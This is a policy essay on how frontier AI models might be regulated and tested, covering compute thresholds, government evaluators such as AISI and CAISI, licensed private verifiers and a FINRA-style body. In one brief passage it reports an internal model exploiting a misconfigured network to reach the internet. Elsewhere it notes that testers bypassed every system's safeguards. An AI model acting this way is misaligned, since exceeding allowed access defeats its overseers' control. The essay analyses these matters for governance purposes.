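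Businesses are still asking for more time. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, points out that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules will cost. The state says it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding. A small company has to decide whether to pay for full compliance or trust the attorney general not to pursue lesser violations.

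The EU and Colorado both delayed or softened their broad rules before companies had to follow them, while California's narrow S.B. 53 took effect on schedule. Two cases don't prove much, but one obvious explanation is that a law covering every employer and lender gives thousands of companies a reason to lobby against it. S.B. 53 gave only a few companies a reason to do so, and one of them, Anthropic, supported the bill.

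China's internet regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025, which shows that a determined government can check many services. But registration has not made Chinese open-weight models safe by the standards of American frontier laws. Z.ai, which works under this system, released GLM-5.2 without publishing a safety framework. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. The system also concentrates on services offered to the Chinese public, so it applies much less to weights that foreigners download.

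### Should the law regulate uses and leave models alone?

Some opponents of frontier laws would regulate only how AI is used. Lorica prefers by default to apply existing law to AI within each industry. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who campaigned against S.B. 1047, compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker can't foresee all these uses, and a rule strict enough for bombs would be absurd for blenders. Andreessen Horowitz also wants the law to punish harmful uses rather than restrict development.

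This works well for lenders and employers, because the threat of a lawsuit makes them careful about which software they buy. It does little to deter an anonymous criminal abroad or someone planning a massacre, whose intended use is already illegal everywhere. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz replied to the governor that once developers have built an unsafe system, there is "no way to enforce" limits on what people do with it. He is largely right about open-weight models, but he overstates the point for closed models, because their developers can monitor customers and cut them off.

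Rules about use also start too late for some of the dangers. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, summarises Amodei's argument that a model inside a laboratory can go wrong, or be stolen, as easily as a released one. In a small example from September, an internal OpenAI model that no customer had used exploited a badly configured network and got limited access to the internet. Regulating the laboratory's own experiments as a "use" would place the rule on the developer before release, which advocates of use-based law wanted to avoid.

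Lorica himself makes an exception here. He thinks concrete security requirements for training make sense, and he wants laboratories to monitor their agents and report serious incidents with internal models, though he remains sceptical of broader limits on development. So even a writer who focuses on how AI is used accepts some duties for developers. The comparison with motors also fails here, because a motor, unlike an AI agent, can't try to escape from the place where it is built.

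### Enforcing a law that covers everyone

A law that covered every developer would apply to a very large number of people. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts more than two million of them. Spending an hour on each would take one full-time official about 1,000 years. Most of the models are copies or small modifications of others and pose no unusual danger, so nearly all that time would be wasted.

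Dangerous developers are also the least likely to register. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on an anonymous internet forum. That person was harder to find than Meta. A duty to register would not have helped, because someone willing to leak a model would be unlikely to comply.

Foreign releases are a larger problem, since most of the leading open-weight models in the AISI and Epoch comparisons are Chinese. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. A law that covered every American developer but no Chinese one would not have changed GLM-5.2. It might even have made Chinese models more attractive to American companies if American open-weight developers had faced compliance costs or stopped publishing their models.

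American law can restrict some uses of foreign models. The American companies Fireworks and Together sell access to Chinese open-weight models that they run on their own machines, and Congress could require such hosts to screen requests. Hassabis's plan would keep foreign models that fail its tests off the American market. These measures would affect ordinary businesses, which mostly aren't the problem, but not someone who downloads the weights and runs them in private.

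Researchers would bear much of the cost. Ten hours of a lawyer's time, at the roughly $100 an hour that California's economists assumed, would cost about 70 times as much as the $14 of computation that trained s1. A university could easily decide that a paper wasn't worth the expense. Most laws avoid this by exempting research. The EU exempts models that serve only scientific research and development, and China's measures exclude developers that don't offer their services to the public.

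But a research exemption leaves a gap when researchers publish their weights. Evo 2, which came from a non-profit research institute, is the kind of model a broad law would be meant to catch. An exemption that ends when the weights become public would protect experiments inside the laboratory and still allow a check before anyone else could download the model.

### Light duties for many and heavy duties for a few

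Many of the objections to universal coverage concern its cost, so the natural compromise is to place light duties on most developers and heavier ones on those whose models are dangerous. The existing American and EU texts have tiers, but none requires the developer of a mid-sized open-weight model to check whether the model is dangerous before publishing it.

A baseline for such developers would not have to cover everyone. Suppose it applied from 10²⁴ FLOP of the developer's own computation and included scientific models. Training at that level costs about $1.4 million at the prices used earlier for the 10²⁶ run. The baseline would cover all eight open-weight models for which Epoch made estimates, as well as Evo 2. It would not cover the team behind s1 or a firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own contracts, so most of the small custom models that worry Sacks would be exempt.

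The list of duties could be short. Every developer would name a responsible person and report serious incidents. Developers above a compute threshold would also run a standard set of tests for dangerous skills before releasing a model or its weights. If the results were above a fixed capability threshold, the heavier duties would apply, whatever the company's size or revenue.

The computation for such tests seems cheap, judging by AISI's prices. One long attempt at a simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten would cost about $460. Expert staff and biology tests would add far more, and somebody has to write the tests and keep them secret. But even $50,000 would be under 4% of the cost of the smallest covered training run. That is still a noticeable sum for a university with a grant, so a public body could reasonably pay it.

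The compromise has weaknesses that no choice of threshold removes. A developer can avoid the heavy duties by running the tests badly, because nobody checks the tests of developers under light duties. Someone could distil a dangerous skill into a small model using far less than 10²⁴ FLOP. As training gets more efficient, legislators would also have to keep lowering the threshold, and each time more small developers would object.

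Industry groups may also suspect that lawmakers will add to a light baseline over time. Adding a duty to an existing register of developers is easier than creating a register. Colorado's experience suggests the opposite danger, that lawmakers will weaken a broad rule until it requires little more than notices. A baseline limited to a few dozen or a few hundred developers would probably face less pressure to weaken it than a rule for every employer in a state, but much more than S.B. 53 did.

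The evidence on how abilities spread supports this kind of baseline better than it supports covering every developer. Models within months of the frontier cost millions of dollars to train, so their developers outnumber the largest companies but are still few enough to identify. Hiring and lending tools and chatbots for children need separate rules based on use, because a test for cyberattack skills doesn't measure whether a lender treats people fairly.

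For open-weight models, the heavier duties would have to begin before the weights are published. If the baseline required only a report, a developer could publish a bad test result and the model at the same time.

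## Should a government body test AI models itself?

A rule that depends on how dangerous a model is requires someone to measure that danger. Developers test their own models, but a company about to launch a product has an obvious reason not to test too thoroughly. Britain and the United States have each set up a public body that can run its own tests. Britain opened AISI, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. The Biden administration created an American equivalent, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI. Both bodies test models before release, but neither can compel a developer to provide one.

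### How an evaluation works

An evaluation starts some weeks before a launch, when the developer lets the evaluators use a nearly finished model, usually over a connection to the developer's servers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the company decides for each release whether to give this access, and gives it under a non-disclosure agreement. Vinh Nguyen used to be chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency.

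The kind of access matters as much as the timing. A finished model refuses many dangerous requests. Evaluators who get only that version can test how hard the refusals are to bypass, but they may badly underestimate what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. To measure that, they need a version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse.

The evaluators then run tests in each area of risk. The AI Security Institute's listed subjects include cyberattacks, the strength of safeguards, AI's influence on people's views, and a model's ability to do AI research or copy itself without help. Some tests are sets of questions with known answers. In others, evaluators give the model a computer and a task, such as breaking into a practice network. To test safeguards, specialists try to trick the model into helping with something it should refuse.

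Finally, the evaluators report to the developer, which can repair a weakness, add a safeguard, delay the launch or do nothing.

One example is the two institutes' joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1, published in December 2024. They tested the model on cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development, and compared it with older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one test, the American evaluators gave the models 40 publicly available hacking puzzles. The best older model solved 14 and o1 solved 18, including three that none of the older models solved, all about cryptography. In most other respects, o1 performed about as well as the older models.

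OpenAI could conclude that o1 was modestly better at hacking than earlier models, but not that it was safe to release, because neither institute had set a score at which a model becomes too dangerous. The evaluators also had limited time and might have found more with another week. They gave OpenAI their findings before it launched o1 on 5 December, but the public didn't see them until 13 days later.

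AISI later pooled two years of its results in a *Frontier AI Trends Report*. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports its finding that AISI's specialists could get round the protections of every system they tested, but that the time they needed to find a general method of doing so had risen from minutes to several hours. That is progress, though a few hours of an expert's time is not much of an obstacle to a hostile government.

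Tests also become outdated as models improve. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, mentions that two OpenAI tools broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. Once models can pass the hardest test, it no longer shows how much better the next model is, and evaluators have to build a harder one. Nguyen and colleagues say there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Results often come without a measure of uncertainty, and a developer may change a model the week after it is tested. Nguyen and colleagues would tell the public that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. These problems affect both public and private evaluators, and are a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety.

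### What the June 2026 order set up

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says President Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) says technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the ceremony. Twelve days later, Trump signed a scaled-back version in private.

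The signed text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) asks agencies to develop a classified set of tests for models' cyber skills. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The review can therefore start well before a public launch. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

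The order expressly rules out using this voluntary review to create a compulsory licence. The review covers only cyber skills, which makes it narrower than most descriptions suggest. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological virus would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI's own agreements with developers fill some of this gap because they also cover biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

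The order doesn't mention CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge and requires them only to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST. Davis Wright Tremaine still expects the agencies to build on CAISI's evaluations, since so much of the government's expertise is there. Outsiders couldn't easily check whether they do, because the terms the administration settled in August were still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

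### Improvised interventions

The administration intervened directly while its agencies were working out the voluntary system. VandeHei and Allen reported in July that fears of cyberattacks had pushed officials into "improvised regulation twice this summer", and that some officials privately thought a completely hands-off policy was untenable.

The first case was the June export-control ban on foreign nationals' use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The second was the administration's request that OpenAI restrict the release of GPT-5.6 to selected users. *VandeHei and Allen* also count this as an occasion when Washington restricted or delayed access, which suggests that OpenAI largely complied. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had just seen the government restrict the use of Anthropic's models.

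That month, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had gone beyond making requests. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't approve releases. Both accounts could be true, since choosing a model's early users is different from approving its launch. The difference would matter little to a hospital that wanted to use the model to find security flaws in its software but wasn't among the chosen users.

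Both interventions came before the administration had finished its testing framework, so there was no agreed test that either company could have passed to get the restrictions lifted. The interventions weaken the claim that a formal public evaluator would bring government into a field it now leaves alone, because the government was already making decisions there without a published standard.

### What a public evaluator can offer

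Government knows things about weapons that it can't share with a company. Suppose a model gives a tester a recipe for a nerve agent that differs from the published ones in a single step. A government weapons scientist may know at once whether the change ruins the recipe or solves a problem that defeated earlier attempts, while a university chemist may be unable to tell. OpenAI says in its June blueprint that no private company can replicate the government's classified intelligence and its experience of defending against such weapons.

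Tests that rely on secret knowledge are harder to arrange, because the developer may be able to read any questions that evaluators type into a model on its servers. OpenAI therefore wants CAISI to have access to classified computers that can run frontier models. But the developer would then have to trust the government with its model, which is its most valuable property. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading laboratory's models would become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

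The developer also needs to know enough about a bad result to fix the problem. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: a rating for the public, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of what the model can do. They want the levels settled before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more and more without a limit.

A public evaluator has no product to sell and doesn't depend on fees from the companies it examines. Its independence is still limited while access is voluntary, because an institute that embarrasses a developer may not get to test its next model. Staff may also hope to work for the companies later. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, complained that the chair of Britain's research funding agency ARIA had taken a lobbying job with Anthropic and meant to keep both posts. In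 her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called this "a clear conflict of interest". ARIA doesn't test frontier models, but it draws on the same small group of experts as AISI.

The democratic argument is that voters should have some say, through the people they elect, in how much risk a company may impose on them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a British parliamentary report, says such decisions must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. A minister should be easier to hold to account than a private laboratory. But voters can't judge an evaluator whose tests, terms and results are all secret, and the American system was nearly that secretive in its first months. Some secrecy about weapons is unavoidable, but it is much harder to justify hiding which companies take part or how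 long a review lasts.

### Staff, computers and time

The usual doubt is whether a government can test models well. Britain gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the task force that became AISI. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in the 2024 budget. A developer in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act would have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, a thousand times the American sum. These budget figures are old, but the gap between the two institutes seems to have lasted, since Bloomberg described AISI in September 2026 as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

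AISI had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Staff numbers for CAISI are harder to find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that AISI has attracted leading technical people despite paying less than industry, and that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Part of AISI's attraction is presumably the chance to study models that hardly anyone outside the companies has seen. If so, an institute that lost its early access might soon lose staff too.

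Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle than staffing. AISI's attempts at a simulated network cost about $46 each with an open-weight model. Even if a leading closed model cost 20 times as much, 100 attempts would cost $92,000. Secret tests on classified machines would cost far more, because the government would have to buy or reserve the machines.

A government evaluator could harm a developer most by being slow, so OpenAI would allow a model to be released if CAISI lacks the capacity to meet its deadline. Suppose CAISI had two teams that each needed a month per model. They could evaluate 24 models a year, enough for five developers that each released four. But if three developers submitted models in the same week, one model would be released untested, even though CAISI had enough staff for the year's total. A developer that expected a bad result could even submit its model in a busy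 week to try to avoid the test.

Without some deadline, though, an understaffed institute could delay a harmless model for months, and a compulsory test would become an unintended licence. Congress could start the deadline only once the developer had provided all the access CAISI needed, and require CAISI to finish and publish any late evaluation after the launch. OpenAI's proposed ban on unevaluated systems in federal agencies would also help, because a developer that used a missed deadline to launch an untested model would lose its federal customers until a recognised evaluator had tested it.

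OpenAI also wants the law to specify when an updated model needs a new evaluation. The state laws are vague about when an update requires a new report. If every small update required a new evaluation, CAISI would spend its time on models it had already evaluated.

More money wouldn't protect an evaluator from political pressure. Amodei fears favouritism in decisions to block a model, and the same favouritism could affect test results. Officials can also decide who else may test models, as the White House did in September.

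### Britain's institute has no right to test

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first, and also made the request "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. OpenAI declined to comment.

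It is reasonable for a government to secure its own systems before it shares a powerful hacking tool. But reviews take longer when done one after the other. If the Americans used their full 30 days and AISI then needed 30 more, a developer would have to wait two months or launch before the British had finished. Most would probably launch, because the leading developers are at most a few months apart.

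The administration dropped its request on 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried by Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, AISI had been shut out for 17 days. Nobody had broken a law or an agreement, because AISI had always depended on the companies' goodwill.

Members of Parliament were already asking for different kinds of legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Its main concerns are discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress, although people often cite it in the argument about frontier models. It recommends banning the most dangerous uses of AI and regulating others according to risk, which is closer to the EU's high-risk rules than to testing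 models before release.

The business committee's report of 18 November, which bears more directly on AISI, lists ten gaps in British policy. Among them are that there is no legal power to get access to models, no independent check on companies' safety claims and no duty to report incidents. The committee also points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, which is when a public evaluator matters most.

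Ministers had left the question open. On 23 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Narayan's letter (2026) gives no details. Prime Minister Andy Burnham prefers to start with an international agreement, and the committee is gathering evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a convention on AI safety.

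On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to submit models for independent testing. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports his view that making the risks go away is "not as easy" as passing a law. Days earlier the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become normal practice. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites.

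Reynolds has a point about bargaining power, since Britain accounts for only about 3% of the world economy and a company could launch there late or not at all. A British law would also do little about attacks from abroad. If a company kept its model off the British market, a criminal in another country could still use it against a British hospital, and AISI would have had no chance to warn anyone. Much of the value of AISI's work comes from seeing a model before anybody can use it, and a duty that applied only to sales in Britain might not secure that early access.

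His argument is weaker as a defence of the present arrangement, because Britain lost access in September without passing any law. He also assumes that the companies would rather leave than comply, but OpenAI and Anthropic both want compulsory testing in the United States, so abandoning Britain over the same demand would be awkward. The greater danger is that the White House would tell them not to comply. A developer would then have to defy it or stay out of the British market, and would probably stay out. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right that it has the legal power, but the terms would be much more effective if the American government accepted them.

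The American government doesn't have this problem, since most of the leading developers are within its reach and can't easily give up their home market. A legal right to test the most capable models would therefore achieve more for CAISI than for AISI, even though AISI has had more money. Congress could protect AISI's access to models in the same law. OpenAI's blueprint would let developers share models with outside testing partners before or during CAISI's review. If Congress named allied governments' institutes among those partners, a White House official would find it harder to shut AISI out with a phone call.

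## Could licensed private evaluators or an industry-funded body do the testing?

A government evaluator has trouble hiring experts, and it can lose its leaders or its access to models for political reasons. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months in the job. Kahn (2026) writes in *A FINRA for AI?* that the administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. A private organisation could pay market salaries and would be less exposed to quarrels in the White House. But its money would most likely come from the companies whose models it would test.

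In one of the two main designs, the government licenses private evaluators, which compete for developers' business. In the other, the industry funds a single standards body under federal supervision, much as American stockbrokers fund their own regulator.

### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensing competing evaluators comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who call it a regulatory market. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed it when Clark worked at OpenAI, using commercial drones as the example. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) applies it to frontier models.

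Hadfield and Clark think legislatures and agencies can't turn broad aims into technical rules fast enough to keep up with AI. Companies can write technical rules, but then private firms decide how much danger the public should accept. Hadfield and Clark would have government set the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and have private regulators work out how to achieve it.

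A firm would have to show that its methods worked before it got a licence. The law would make every company in the field hire a licensed firm, which could inspect its client, set requirements and collect fines. Government would keep measuring the results and withdraw the licences of firms that fell short. The firms would compete on cost and convenience but, in theory, not on leniency, because each would need to achieve the same result to stay in business.

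Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as their example for frontier models. Government would set a date by which every developer had to hire a licensed company to attack its model's safeguards. A group of experts would grant licences under a general principle, such as high confidence that terrorists couldn't use the model to make certain toxins. The experts would decide what "high confidence" meant and make the requirement more specific as they learned which tests worked.

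The design is better suited to regulating self-driving cars than to preventing catastrophes. Cars crash often enough for government to compare the safety records of different private regulators' clients. Suppose a lax evaluator's clients have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a strict evaluator's clients have a 1% chance. After ten years, the lax evaluator has an 82% chance of a clean record and the strict one a 90% chance, so their records are almost no help in telling which is better. Government would have to judge their methods, which requires experts it lacks.

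Hadfield and Clark concede that government would still need technical staff, but they expect the job to be easier because officials might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. That advantage disappears at the frontier, where there are only about ten companies. Hadfield and Clark also warn that a field with two or three developers probably can't support a competitive market of regulators.

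### The FRONTIER Act's auditors and verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would put a version of this idea into law, alongside a more ordinary audit. Each developer in its middle and top tiers would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would not need a licence. The developer could pay the auditor, but the payment couldn't depend on the findings, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor could see unredacted records, although the developer could make it read them on site and forbid it to take notes.

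Developers in the top tier would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). A new Commerce Department official, the under secretary for AI security, would license IVOs after reviewing their methods, staff qualifications and independence from the AI industry. Unlike an auditor, who checks whether a company kept its promises, an IVO would judge whether the promises were good enough. Its work would cover models the company used only internally.

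An IVO would report at least every six months. It could request access to any records, staff or systems it reasonably needed, and would have to disclose any important limit on that access. Suppose it finds on 1 March that a developer's protection against theft is too weak. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a draft that officials haven't seen. The developer has until 15 March to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO then has a week to say whether that is enough. By 31 March the developer must send the department its response and publish a redacted copy of the report.

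The bill doesn't directly require the developer to follow the IVO's recommendations, although later regulations might. If the IVO sees an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

An IVO would apply a permissive standard, under which a developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, which is 100 deaths on average. If the IVO expects the model's medical discoveries to save 200 lives, it could reasonably approve the model. Many voters would not accept that risk. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make such choices, but the bill would leave much of this one to a private firm.

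Victims of a catastrophe could almost never sue the IVO that had assessed the model. They would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and even then an IVO that had followed the regulations would not be liable. The case for immunity is that no evaluation firm could pay for the damage from an epidemic, and few would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But Congress could solve that problem by capping an IVO's liability at, say, ten times its yearly fees, which would still make a mistake expensive.

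The bill relies on the licence instead. The under secretary must revoke it if models that the IVO verified turn out to lack adequate precautions, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This gives an IVO a reason to list every weakness it can think of. But an IVO also has a reason to list fewer, because the developer chooses which IVO to hire and may prefer one that raises fewer concerns.

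Losing a client would hurt an IVO because the top tier would have perhaps six or eight companies. If four IVOs shared eight clients equally, an IVO that lost one would lose half its business. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether the market is competitive and the IVOs are independent, which suggests that its sponsors see the danger.

The system would also start slowly. The department would have six months to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO once the department had licensed the first available one. The first report might come two years after the law passed.

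### Preventing evaluator shopping

Anthropic's framework says more than the bill about how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a developer chooses the least demanding evaluator. Anthropic suggests that a government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Evaluators' staff might also have to wait before taking a job with a developer.

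The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and question its staff. It would then say in a published review whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions and whether the developer had removed too much from the public version of the report. The evaluator couldn't reveal trade secrets, but the developer generally couldn't restrict anything else it published, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review.

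Anthropic's only firm recommendations are that evaluators be independent, get this access and publish their findings. It presents licensing, ratings, random assignment and pooled funding as options. If Congress adopted only the firm recommendations, each developer would still choose its own evaluator and could pay it directly.

### A standards body modelled on FINRA

FINRA, the non-profit on which Hassabis modelled his proposal, oversees roughly 3,300 brokerage firms and more than 600,000 brokers. Under federal law, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join. Members' fees pay for most of its work, and its board has more seats for outsiders than for people from the industry.

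FINRA writes rules for its members, for example on what a broker must find out about a customer before recommending an investment. It files each proposed rule with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. The SEC normally invites public comments and then approves or rejects the rule, a process that can take up to 240 days.

FINRA's examiners visit firms and read their records, visiting the riskiest firms most often. If they find a violation, FINRA can fine the firm or broker, suspend them, or expel them from the business. The accused can appeal first within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA.

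The table compares these functions with the plan that Hassabis published in July.

| Function | FINRA | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for firms that deal with the public | Voluntary at first; later, any developer that wants to sell a frontier model in the US must use it |
| Rules | FINRA proposes them and the SEC approves them | The body sets benchmarks and test methods; he doesn't say who approves them |
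| Examination | Visits to firms and reviews of their records | Tests of each model before release, partly with federal agencies |
| Advice on good conduct | Mostly binding rules | The body encourages security, staff vetting and published technical details |
| Punishment | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No fines; later, a failed model stays off the market |
| Appeals | FINRA, then the SEC, then the courts | Not described |
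| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry |
| Supervisor | SEC | Federal, but he names no agency |

Hassabis borrows FINRA's funding and supervision more than its methods. FINRA mostly polices how brokers behave and doesn't test every investment before a broker may sell it. A body that had to approve each model would work more like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines one at a time.

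The SEC's approval process would also be too slow for him. He wants the benchmarks updated perhaps every quarter, but the SEC can take eight months to approve a single FINRA rule. The public also can't comment on a test that is kept secret. The supervising agency could instead approve the body's procedure for choosing tests and let the body's staff choose the individual tests.

Giving a private body the power to keep models off the market also raises a legal problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably doesn't let a private body put a company out of business on its own authority. A standards body that blocked a model might face the same objection, so a federal agency would probably have to be able to review the decision before it took effect.

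FINRA has many critics. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren, who accuses it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that an occasional fine of several million dollars is cheaper for some large firms than obeying the rules. When FINRA gained the power to label brokerages as high-risk, it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities disputes, found at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label.

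An AI body might depend on its members even more than FINRA does. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, but perhaps ten developers would fund the AI body, each supplying a large share of the budget. Compulsory fees, set by a formula that the supervising agency controlled, would prevent a developer from threatening to withhold its money, but the body's staff might still hope to work for one of the developers.

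Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the safety organisation LawZero, objects mainly to the voluntary first stage. Kahn reports that Bengio understood the practical case for it but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory, along with independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis does say third-party auditors could help with the assessments.

Supporters can reply that the Trump administration might accept a supervised industry body. Even David Sacks said it was better than having government regulate frontier AI directly. According to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar proposal in which the SEC would supervise the body. The SEC has no expertise in biological weapons, but it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to bodies like FINRA. Congress could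 give the Commerce Department the same authority.

Hassabis suggests that the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Competing evaluators can't do this. Rival developers that privately agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, and federal supervision would reduce that risk.

### Who pays the checker

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each industrial plant there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its emissions and report them to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the regulator.

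The researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under the new rules. These plants couldn't choose their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent institutions visited some of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

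Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the old system's failure wasn't just due to dishonest people becoming auditors. The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers made several at once. For example, random assignment might do little without the repeat measurements.

Measuring emissions is also easier than judging a frontier model. Two honest engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. Evaluators can repeat a hacking test in much the same way, but they may honestly disagree about whether a developer could lose control of its model. Gujarat's system would improve the reporting of repeatable test results much more than the reporting of such judgments.

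| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | Who repeats the checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Nobody routinely |
| Gujarat, new system | Random assignment | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Independent engineers, for a sample of readings |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer; top tier chooses from licensed IVOs | The developer, unless regulations change this | For the top tier, the Commerce Department can order another assessment |
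| Anthropic's framework | The developer, or perhaps random assignment | Left open; perhaps government or a common fund | Perhaps a government agency, later |
| Hassabis's plan | Nobody; there is one body | Mostly industry | Not addressed |

The Gujarat results pose a problem for regulatory markets. Hadfield and Clark want companies to be able to switch regulators easily, because competition depends on it, but the experiment took away companies' choice of auditor. An agency could keep some competition by giving more assignments to evaluators whose results held up when others repeated their tests. Evaluators would then compete on accuracy rather than on pleasing developers.

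Credit-rating agencies had the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat's old system. A bank that wanted to sell securities backed by mortgages could show its plans to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that had received that rating that year.

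Hadfield and Clark blame weak government for this failure, noting that the rating agencies were protected from lawsuits and had no formal supervision. They are at least partly right. The FRONTIER Act would supervise IVOs much more closely than anyone supervised Moody's, but the client would still choose the checker and the law would still shield the checker from most lawsuits, as in the old ratings market.

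Random assignment has also proved hard to enact. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to new securities. Congress replaced the board with a study in the final law, and the SEC never adopted the plan.

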